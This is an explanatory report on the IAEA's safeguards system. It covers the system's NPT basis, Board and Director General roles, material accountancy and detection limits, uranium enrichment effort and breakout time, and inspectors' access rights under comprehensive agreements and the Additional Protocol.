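# IAEA enforcement powers, their record against Iraq, North Korea and Iran, and what it implies for an AI agency

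## What the IAEA is and whom it polices

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It began work in 1957 and had 182 member states in September 2026, according to *Southern Africa*, an allAfrica report on that month's annual conference. Its checks, called safeguards, use accounting, inspections and monitoring to test a state's declarations about its nuclear material. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires nearly all states without nuclear weapons to accept them.

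The IAEA can inspect, declare that a state has broken its obligations, and report that state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot make the state stop. Proposals for an international body to prevent dangerous AI development often use the IAEA as their model, so how this arrangement has worked in practice matters for AI governance too.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear explosive needs a material whose atoms split and cause others to split fast enough to sustain a chain reaction. Weapon builders have relied on two such materials, highly enriched uranium (used in the Hiroshima bomb) and plutonium (used in the Nagasaki bomb). Producing either one in quantity is usually the hardest part of a weapons programme, so international control focuses much more on the material than on bomb designs.

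Uranium comes out of the ground as a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by weight, nowadays mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. One centrifuge achieves very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands in a chain. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors use or to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers want.

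Most of the sorting in uranium enrichment happens early. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant that loses none of those 7 reaches 4 per cent by removing about 825 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves 175. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and the work required is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but a stock of reactor fuel is still most of the way to bomb material.

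Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and, over some days, decays into plutonium-239. Every reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes some, whatever its owner intends. A state can extract the plutonium by dissolving the used fuel and separating it out, which is called reprocessing. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can be separated chemically, without centrifuges, but the used fuel is so radioactive that the work must be done by remote control behind heavy shielding. Some countries reprocess for civilian reasons, to recycle the plutonium into new fuel.

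The legal definitions reflect this overlap. Article XX of the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, classes plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium as "special fissionable material". Uranium counts as enriched once its share of the lighter isotopes exceeds the natural level, so power station fuel and the core of a weapon fall into the same category. Natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium are classed as "source material". Permitted and forbidden programmes can use the same materials and machines, and the difference lies in what they use them for. Inspectors cannot measure that, so safeguards begin with the amount of material and its location.

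### A promoter with a checking role

The idea for the agency came from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material to an international body for peaceful use. Governments signed the agency's Statute in October 1956, and much of it describes a bank for nuclear material. Members could deposit material with the agency, which would store it, guard it against theft and seizure, spread it geographically so that no one region held too much, and issue it to approved projects in member states.

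The IAEA's first duty under Article II of its statute is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. Its second is to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Under Article III, safeguards applied to whatever the agency supplied or supervised, and beyond that only where states asked for them, so a member that built a reactor with its own money and uranium did not have to admit inspectors.

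The bank never did much business, because supplier countries preferred to deal with their customers directly. The penalties in the Statute still date from that plan. The agency can cut off its help and call for the return of what it has lent, which is a serious threat only to a state that has borrowed from it.

### The bargain of 1968

What turned an optional service into an obligation was the NPT, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Its terms, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the copy that the UN's disarmament office publishes, amount to an exchange between states that had the bomb and states that did not. Four articles carry it:

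- **Article II.** States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them.
- **Article III.** The same states promise to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities.
- **Article IV.** All parties keep an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those able to help others with it promise to do so.
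- **Article VI.** All parties, including those with nuclear weapons, promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

Article IV prohibits no specific technology. It requires only that peaceful activity conform with Articles I and II, which ban spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. A state can therefore argue that it is free to enrich uranium or separate plutonium as long as it declares the work and builds no bomb, and no sentence in the treaty plainly contradicts that argument. Article III also requires inspectors to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development.

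The obligations also differ in how far anyone can check them. Article III comes with inspectors and a timetable. A state must start negotiating its safeguards agreement by the time it joins the treaty (the first members had 180 days), and the agreement must be in force within eighteen months of the start of talks. Article VI has no inspectors and no deadline beyond "an early date". Non-nuclear states have complained about this for decades, and it is part of why many of them resist tighter inspections of their own.

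The agreements that Article III requires are modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. A state that signs one of these comprehensive safeguards agreements accepts checks on all its peaceful nuclear material "for the exclusive purpose" of verifying that none of it goes to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The word "exclusive" protects the state by denying inspectors a general licence to look into its military or industrial affairs.

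The treaty contains no penalty for a breach and names no body to decide whether one has occurred. It mentions the Security Council only once, as a recipient of the notice a state must send three months before withdrawing. The rules for responding to a violation are in the IAEA's Statute, the safeguards agreements and the UN Charter.

### Who is exempt

Under Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that test: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Article III requires only the treaty's other members to accept IAEA inspections, so these five have no obligation to accept any.

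They have nonetheless signed what the agency calls voluntary offer agreements. The United States and Britain made the first such offers in the 1960s, largely because West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that inspections would burden only their own nuclear firms. The agency checks declared material only in selected facilities, and the state may take material out. In its safeguards statement, the IAEA (2024) could therefore conclude only that the material it had covered in the five states stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards "as provided for in the agreements". For 2024, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) counted ten such facilities across all five countries, compared with the inspectors' worldwide total of more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

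There is a reasonable case for exempting states that may lawfully have nuclear weapons. Safeguards exist to show that a state has not moved material into weapons, and these states can move as much as they like, so a clean result would prove little. But this does not answer the complaint that the exemption is unfair, since the agency does the least inspection in the countries with the most dangerous material.

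India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons; Israel neither confirms nor denies having them, though outside experts generally assume it does. The 1967 cut-off prevents all three from joining as nuclear-weapon states, so they would have to disarm to join. They have item-specific agreements, the type the agency concludes with states outside the treaty, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Such an agreement covers particular reactors, fuel or equipment and leaves the rest of the country's nuclear industry closed to inspectors. Often a foreign supplier insisted on the safeguards, because Article III also forbids NPT parties to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state without them. Nuclear Engineering International,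 a trade magazine, reported in its account of the agency's findings for 2023 that the IAEA lacks access to some nuclear facilities in these three countries and in the five recognised nuclear powers.

North Korea, the ninth state with nuclear weapons, was once a party to the treaty but announced that it was leaving. So the agency does not carry out comprehensive inspections in any country that now has nuclear weapons.

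According to its own summary, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, five had voluntary offer agreements and three had item-specific agreements. Many of the 182 have little or no nuclear material. Fifteen of them worked under an old simplified arrangement for such countries, which is so limited that the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them. By 2025 that number had fallen to eleven, according to an Egyptian press report, Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. Three more non-nuclear parties to the NPT still had no agreement in force at the end of 2025, more than half a century after the treaty set its deadline.

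### Who does what

Inspectors belong to the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff. Under the Statute, the staff may not take instructions from any government, and inspectors report any breach they find to the Director General. He passes the report to the Board of Governors but does not himself decide whether a state is in breach. He runs the staff but is "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board, which appoints him for four years with the approval of the member states.

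Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has been Director General since 2019. In November 2026 he nominated a Russian official, Alexei Ferapontov, as one of his deputies. Ukraine, which has sanctions on Ferapontov, called the choice unacceptable, and Grossi answered that appointments fell within his powers and had no geopolitical meaning. La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026) reported that he was also a candidate for UN Secretary-General at the time, so he needed at least nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from its permanent members. A Director General may need the support of the governments he works with, whatever the Statute provides about independence, though none of this shows that Grossi changed a finding to please one.

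The Board of Governors, which has 35 members, makes decisions about states. The member countries elect 22 of them for two-year terms, with seats allocated by region. The outgoing Board designates the other 13 from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide and within each region, and in practice the big nuclear powers always have seats. In September 2026 the member countries elected eleven Board members, including Angola, Brazil, Kuwait and New Zealand, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026). Each governor has one vote, and no country has a veto. The Board decides by a simple majority of those present and voting, except on the budget and any other matters for which it has chosen to require two-thirds. Abstentions do not count, so a resolution against a state can pass with fewer than 18 votes in favour.

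All the members meet once a year in the General Conference. It approves the budget, elects governors, and can suspend a country that persistently violates its obligations, but only on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds majority. It may discuss anything within the scope of the Statute. Under Article V, the Conference must approve reports to the UN, except reports of noncompliance (a breach of a safeguards agreement, as found by the Board).

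The UN Security Council is separate from the agency. Article III of the Statute describes it as the organ with the main responsibility for international peace and security, and the agency must notify it when a matter within the Council's competence comes up. Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent and can each veto a decision, and these are the same five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Russia or the United States can be outvoted when a case is before the agency's Board, but either can veto action once the case reaches the Council.

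Article III.D requires the agency to carry out all its work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". The clause is subject to the Statute and to any agreements a state has signed, so a government cannot properly cite its sovereignty to refuse an inspection it has already accepted. The agency has only the powers over a country that the country has consented to, and cannot claim access that no agreement provides. In hard cases, the dispute is usually over how much the country consented to.

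In outline, enforcement runs as follows:

1. **Declare.** The state tells the IAEA what nuclear material and facilities it has.
2. **Inspect.** The agency's inspectors check the declaration against what they see and measure.
3. **Find.** The Board of Governors decides whether the state is in noncompliance.
4. **Report.** The Board reports the noncompliance to the Security Council.
5. **Coerce.** The Security Council, or individual governments acting without it, impose sanctions or use force.

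The IAEA can report a state's noncompliance, withhold its own assistance and suspend a member's privileges, but it cannot impose sanctions, close a plant or seize material that a state refuses to give up.

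## What safeguards measure, and why they do not stop a state from getting close to a bomb

Paragraphs 1 and 2 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, confine the IAEA to verifying that a state's peaceful nuclear material does not end up in weapons. Paragraph 28 sets the working objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". Diversion means moving material out of peaceful use, either into weapons or "for purposes unknown".

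That addition lowers the burden of proof. Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon (Carlson 2022, *IAEA safeguards*), so the agency does not have to show what missing material was for. The Board of Governors still needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not. Carlson also noted that Article III of the NPT gives safeguards the broader purpose of "preventing diversion", while safeguards agreements commit inspectors only to verifying that none has happened.

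Neither text makes it an aim to keep a state from becoming able to build a bomb. INFCIRC/153 does not limit how many centrifuges a state may have, how far it may enrich uranium or how much material it may stockpile. The IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary lists three objectives for a state with a comprehensive agreement, all concerning breaches of the rules: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency's planners map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, but only to decide where to inspect, and their method excludes any judgement about whether the state intends to follow any of those routes.

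### Nuclear bookkeeping

Paragraph 29 of INFCIRC/153 makes material accountancy the basic tool. The state and the IAEA divide its nuclear industry into "material balance areas", such as a storage vault or one part of a factory, chosen so that someone can measure everything that goes in or out. The operator keeps a running account for each area. Periodically, usually once a year, the operator also measures everything actually present. The two results give the accounting equation:

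*Material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory*

Receipts here include anything produced inside the area, and shipments include measured waste. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and then finds 117 kg on the premises, 3 kg are unaccounted for.

The significance of those 3 kg depends on the type of plant. A power reactor uses fuel assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count, so the difference should be zero and anything else needs explaining. At a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas, the accounts almost never balance exactly, because instruments have errors, material sticks inside pipes and filters, and some ends up in scrap that is hard to measure. The difference can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

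Inspectors verify the operator's figures by checking records against each other and measuring a random sample of containers themselves. The glossary gives the formula for the sample size: n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of containers, D the number a diverter would have to empty, and β the accepted chance of missing all of them. Suppose a store has 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. A state that wanted 8 kg would have to empty four. For a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors must check 53 cans. If the state instead removes a little from every can, counting cans does not help, and inspectors have to rely on precise measurement.

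### How much, and how soon

A "significant quantity" is the IAEA's term for the approximate amount of material from which a state could make one bomb, including an allowance for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, it is the amount that contains 75 kg of uranium-235.

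"Timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The 2022 glossary gives estimates of these conversion times. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quoted the corresponding detection goals from the 2001 edition:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
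| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency may accept longer detection times in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared activities. An advisory group of technical experts proposed the original numbers in 1977, and the IAEA adopted them as guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

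Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, thought the quantities were far too high. His organisation estimated that a skilled designer could get a 20-kiloton explosion, roughly the size of the Nagasaki bomb, from 3 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of highly enriched uranium, and it wanted the IAEA to cut both thresholds to about an eighth. It estimated 6 kg and 16 kg for a designer with little technical skill. Once manufacturing losses are added, the official figures look reasonable for a beginner's first weapon but too high for an experienced team.

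### A plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium

The quantity goal is hardest to meet at a large reprocessing plant. The glossary gives the expected measurement error for such a plant's annual balance as 1 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for an enrichment plant and 25 per cent for a waste store.

At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent gives the material balance a standard error, or sigma, of 80 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years when no plutonium has been removed, they must set the alarm threshold at 1.645 sigma, about 132 kg. A state that removed exactly 132 kg would still escape detection half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.645 sigma larger. The total is about 3.3 sigma,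 or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

A state that took a single significant quantity, 8 kg, from this plant would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6.

The physicist Marvin Miller made this argument in 1990 about the plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho, and calculated 246 kg for a slightly smaller flow of plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, found that the assumed error was still 1 per cent, and the 2022 glossary uses the same figure. This benchmark comes from operating experience in the 1970s, so a modern plant may do better. But it would have to do more than thirty times better to detect the loss of 8 kg from an annual balance alone.

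Lyman, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, collected cases in which discrepancies had gone unresolved for years. At a Japanese plant making plutonium fuel, the discrepancy had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Most or all of it was probably dust inside the sealed work cabinets, but the instrument that measured the dust had an error of about 15 per cent, too large to rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and did not get the figure below 10 kg until late 1996. Lyman did not claim that anyone had diverted plutonium in these cases. But they show that a discrepancy can lead to years of argument about measurement even in a cooperative country, and an uncooperative one could use the same argument to hide diversion.

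### What seals, cameras and faster accounts add

Because the accounts alone are too imprecise, inspectors also watch the material. They put seals on containers and doors, some with a fibre-optic loop that records every opening, and install cameras and radiation detectors that work when no inspector is present. The aim is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. If an inspector has measured a container and its seal is intact a year later, inspectors do not need to measure it again. If a seal is broken or a camera fails, they have to measure the material again to find out whether any is missing.

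Seals work best on items that stay in place, but in a reprocessing plant the plutonium flows through tanks and pipes. The IAEA therefore also uses near-real-time accounting, in which the operator supplies up-to-date inventory data and closes the balance much more often. If the plant in the example closed its balance weekly, about 160 kg would pass through between balances. Sigma, at one per cent of that, would be 1.6 kg, and 3.3 sigma would be just over 5 kg. That is less than a significant quantity, 8 kg, so in theory weekly accounts would catch a sudden theft of that amount.

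Weekly accounts are much weaker against slow diversion. A state that took 160 grams a week would have 8 kg after fifty weeks, and each week's loss would be a tenth of that week's measurement error. If the errors are random, they partly cancel when the weekly results are added up, so the error for the year would be about 11 kg instead of 80. The detectable loss would then be about 37 kg, still well above the 8 kg taken. If an instrument always reads slightly high, its errors don't cancel and most of the improvement disappears. Lyman says that a full clean-out and measurement of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly accounts have to rely on estimates of what is still inside the equipment.

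His most awkward example was Thorp, a British reprocessing plant whose operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational in 2001. A feed pipe there leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, more than twenty significant quantities. The accounts first showed an anomaly in March 2005, eight months after the leak began. The plant's accountants noticed the problem before its safety instruments detected it, but they were trying to help the operator.

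Bunn's lecture notes, *International Safeguards*, give a more favourable account. Bunn says that frequent partial inventories, cameras and monitoring throughout a plant should reveal the unusual activity that a diversion involves, even when the totals do not, but that the effectiveness of these measures is hard to quantify. Both points seem right. A state that diverts plutonium has to get it out of the building past detectors, and the 264 kg figure ignores that risk. Nobody has a comparable figure for the combined system.

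### How close 60 per cent is to 90

The reprocessing example concerns a state that cheats, but a state can also come close to a weapon while all its nuclear material is accounted for, as Iran's uranium shows. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each.

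Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which allow for the fact that sorting isotopes is harder when one of them is rare. For a plant that turns an amount F of feed into an amount P of product and an amount W of waste, or "tails", the formula is:

*Work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))*

The small letters stand for the share of uranium-235 in each stream. With natural uranium as feed (0.711 per cent) and tails of 0.3 per cent, 1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent takes 218 kg of feed and about 193 units of work. Making the 1.5 kg of 60 per cent uranium needed to produce that 1 kg takes about 188.4 of those units, or between 97 and 98 per cent of the work. Enriching it from 60 to 90 per cent takes only 4.5 more.

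The same formula gives the effort needed for one significant quantity at 90 per cent from different starting points. The last column assumes a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year:

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work already done | Enrichment time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 0% | 13 months |
| 4 per cent (reactor fuel) | 673 kg | 66% | 132 days |
| 20 per cent | 126 kg | 90% | 37 days |
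| 60 per cent | 42 kg | 98% | 9 days |

These are ideal figures. A real operator would lose some uranium and spend time reconnecting centrifuges, but could also save work by stripping the last batch less thoroughly. Miller, quoted by Cochran, estimated that a plant of this size would cover about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts, so a secret one would be hard to find.

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is above the 20 per cent threshold at which the IAEA classes material as usable in a weapon without further enrichment. A bomb made from it would be larger and heavier than one made from 90 per cent enriched uranium, which matters more for a missile warhead than for a first test.

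### Latency and breakout

Nuclear latency is the ability to build a bomb quickly without having decided to build one. Analysts usually express it as breakout time, the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, not counting the time needed to make the weapon itself. Breakout time depends on the size and enrichment of the stockpile and on the number and quality of the centrifuges. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of at least a year. It had to set special limits to do this because Iran's safeguards agreement contained none.

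Under such an agreement a state may enrich uranium, stockpile it and shorten its breakout time while inspectors measure each new batch. Bunn writes that the system lets states get "right up to the edge of nuclear weapons capability" before they leave it. A state could then give the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal, expel the inspectors and use its stockpile for weapons. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 also lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, in practice submarine fuel, as long as it tells the agency and promises not to make explosives with it. Bunn knew of no state that had used this provision when he wrote his notes.

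A state can get close to a bomb under safeguards because the bargain in Article IV of the NPT left room for peaceful enrichment. When governments negotiated INFCIRC/153 in 1970 and 1971, many expected nuclear power to become central to their economies. Bunn called the result a compromise between states that wanted intrusive checks, largely those that would not face them, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, and states that wanted to protect their civil industries. Paragraph 4 therefore repeats the treaty's rule against hampering a country's development, and paragraph 8 limits inspectors to the minimum information they need. States that could win these limits on inspection were unlikely to accept a ban on the industry itself.

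Critics reply that detection then comes too late to be useful. Cochran noted that, by the agency's own figures, a state may take seven to ten days to make bomb parts from metal, but the detection goal for that material is one month. The parts could therefore be ready before inspectors were due to notice anything missing. Shortening the goal would not solve the problem, because even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. In his view, a month might not be enough for the IAEA's staff to write a report, the Board to consider it and the Security Council to receive it.

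The conversion times assume that the state has already built its workshops, practised with substitute metals and tested every other component of the bomb. A state that has not done this needs longer, and the preparations may give it away. Inspections also provide warning, because a government that wants to use a declared stockpile has to break seals, reconnect centrifuges or shut the inspectors out, and other countries would notice. Without inspectors, they might learn of it only from a test explosion. This warning is still of little use unless some government can act on it within weeks. Air forces can act that quickly, but sanctions usually cannot work in that time, so a short breakout time tends to favour military responses over diplomatic ones.

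### Whether being close is an advantage

Political scientists disagree about what a state gains by stopping short of a weapon. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Influence without Arms* (2024) that the ability to build a bomb can deter enemies, since an attack might push the state into building one, but that this works best when the state already has the technology and visibly holds back. Tristan Volpe reached a related conclusion about bargaining in *Leveraging Latency* (2023). A state needs enough capability for others to believe its threat to build weapons, but not so much that they disbelieve its promise to refrain.

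Latency can also attract an attack. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack nuclear facilities, or consider doing so, where the two countries had fought before, where their interests diverged, and where the state with the programme was highly autocratic. Whether centrifuges protect a country or endanger it may therefore depend on its government and its relations with other states. The evidence is limited, because few states have been in this position and most of those had allies or other weapons that could explain why they were or were not attacked.

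### Limiting the technology itself

If inspection cannot make a large enrichment industry safe, the alternative is to restrict who has one. *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (1997), a paper published by the Nautilus Institute, traced this idea to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Governments later wrote a weaker version, the bank for nuclear material, into the IAEA's Statute. They reviewed the question at length in the late 1970s and early 1980s but kept national control.

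Later proposals have mostly tried to stop more countries from starting enrichment or reprocessing. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas at Austin concluded that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. Its 2014 press release, *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material*, urged governments to halt the spread of both activities. Lyman proposed a test that would also apply to existing plants. Governments should forbid these activities unless inspectors can give highly credible assurance of detecting every significant diversion in time. Exporting countries already partly limit the spread through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines call for special controls on sensitive exports, including enrichment plants.

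A halt would let the present owners keep their plants while asking every other country to give up something that Article IV appears to promise. But it would make detection much easier. If a country has agreed not to enrich at all, a single hall of centrifuges is a breach, and inspectors who find it do not have to show that any uranium is missing. The warning would come before the country had a stockpile, when a bomb was still a year or more away.

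## Where inspectors may go and how a state can refuse them

Inspectors' right to enter a site depends on the state's safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Article XII.A.6 of the IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone who works with the material or equipment under safeguards. But Article XII grants these rights only "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement". In most countries the arrangement is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the model for those agreements, INFCIRC/153, gives inspectors much narrower access.

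### Five kinds of visit

| Visit | When the agency may make it | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspection | To check the state's first declaration and later changes, or material entering or leaving the country | Places where the declaration, or an inspection connected with it, shows nuclear material; notified shipments | 1 week; 24 hours for shipments |
| Routine inspection | To check reports, records and stocks | Agreed "strategic points" | 24 hours at plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium above 5 per cent; otherwise 1 week |
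| Design information verification | To check that a plant matches its drawings | The plant | 1 week |
| Special inspection | When the state reports a possible loss, or its information is not adequate | Further places, "in agreement with the State" | As soon as possible after consultation |
| Complementary access | To rule out undeclared activity or resolve a question about a declaration | Declared sites and, with restrictions, any place the agency names | 24 hours; 2 hours for some visits to declared sites |

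Complementary access is available only where a state has accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to its agreement.

The IAEA carries out ad hoc inspections at the start of an agreement, before it and the state have settled the details of routine inspections. During these inspections, inspectors may go wherever the state has declared nuclear material, but they may enter a building the state did not list only if an inspection indicates that nuclear material is there.

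Routine inspections replace ad hoc inspections once the state and the agency have agreed on strategic points, the spots in a plant where inspectors can best measure or watch the material. A typical one is the input tank of a reprocessing plant. Inspectors may read the records, take measurements, test the operator's instruments, and use seals and cameras. They may not operate equipment and must ask the staff to do it. State officials may accompany them as long as this causes no delay. Inspectors have no right to enter a neighboring warehouse on a routine visit.

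The state can also object to the amount of inspection. Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153 caps it at 50 person-days a year for a reactor. For a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly cap is 30 × √E person-days, with a floor of 450, where E is roughly the plant's stock or yearly flow in kilograms of plutonium (uranium counts for less, depending on its enrichment). A plant with a yearly flow of 8 tonnes of plutonium could receive up to about 2,680 person-days a year, the equivalent of nine inspectors working full time. The agency may make some routine inspections at random and without notice, but when practicable it must tell the state the general periods in which to expect them.

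In design information verification, inspectors compare the building with its drawings, checking, for instance, for a pipe that bypasses a measuring tank. They do this "in co-operation with the State", and states usually contest how early they must hand over the drawings.

### Special inspections and the "essential and urgent" clause

Paragraph 73 lets the agency request a special inspection if it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate for the agency to do its job. Under INFCIRC/153, a special inspection is the only way for inspectors to reach a place that the state has not declared and that no earlier inspection has pointed to.

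Paragraph 77 requires the two sides to consult at once, but the agency gets the extra access only if the state agrees. If the state disputes the need for access, it can ask the Board of Governors to consider it, and either side can take an unresolved dispute to three arbitrators. Each side names one, and those two choose a chairman. If either side has not named an arbitrator after 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one, and the same applies if the two arbitrators have not chosen a chairman after another 30. Two months could pass before the tribunal met, far longer than the seven to ten days in which a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts.

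Paragraph 18 covers such cases. If the Director General reports the matter and the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent" to verify that no material has gone into weapons, the Board can call on the state to act without delay, even while arbitration is under way. The state then has no legal excuse for waiting. But inspectors still cannot force their way in, and North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 after the Board had used this language. Requesting a special inspection amounts to a public accusation, which helps explain why the agency has hardly done so since.

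### What the Additional Protocol adds

After its inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA reviewed its methods in a project called Programme 93+2. According to the IAEA's account of that review, the agency could introduce environmental sampling, satellite imagery and earlier design information under existing agreements, but it needed new legal authority to demand information about, and access to, every part of a country's nuclear industry, from mines to waste. The Board approved a model text for this, the Additional Protocol, in 1997.

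A state with a Protocol must declare much that INFCIRC/153 leaves out, such as uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. It must also submit its approved plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can then compare what the state says it is building with what it mines, makes and buys.

The Protocol also provides for complementary access, which lets the agency ask to visit "[a]ny location specified by the Agency" on 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. This right is narrower than inspection anywhere at any time, as people sometimes describe it. The model text forbids the agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and the agency must normally let the state answer a question about a declaration before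 asking for access. At a place the state has not declared, inspectors may at first take only environmental samples. If the state cannot admit them, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them at a neighbouring place or by other means. A state may also insist on managed access, for example by covering equipment to protect commercial secrets or to keep weapons-relevant designs from spreading.

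Even so, a Protocol changes what the agency can conclude. NTI, an American nuclear-security non-profit, judges that without one the ability to detect undeclared activities is "substantially reduced". For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the agency reports that *declared* material stayed in peaceful use. If a Protocol is also in force, the agency can, after a long evaluation, draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* the country's material did. In June 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) put the number of states with that conclusion at 75, with another 63 still under evaluation.

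Those 138 states had both kinds of agreement in force at the end of 2025. Guinea and Somalia brought both into force in 2026, raising the total to 140 of the 184 states with comprehensive agreements. Until then, they were two of the last three non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without a comprehensive agreement. The third is Equatorial Guinea, according to the list that the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor compiled at the end of 2024.

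The countries without a Protocol in force are few but important. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) lists every state whose Protocol the Board has approved, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela are not on it. Algeria, Belarus and Malaysia had signed Protocols but not brought them into force. Iran signed in 2003, applied its Protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and it has long argued that countries without nuclear weapons should not accept new duties while those with them fail to disarm.

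The nuclear-weapon states also have Protocols, with terms they chose themselves. NTI (2021) notes that the American one contains a national-security exemption and is meant to help the agency develop techniques for use in other countries. The British and French versions have no such exemption.

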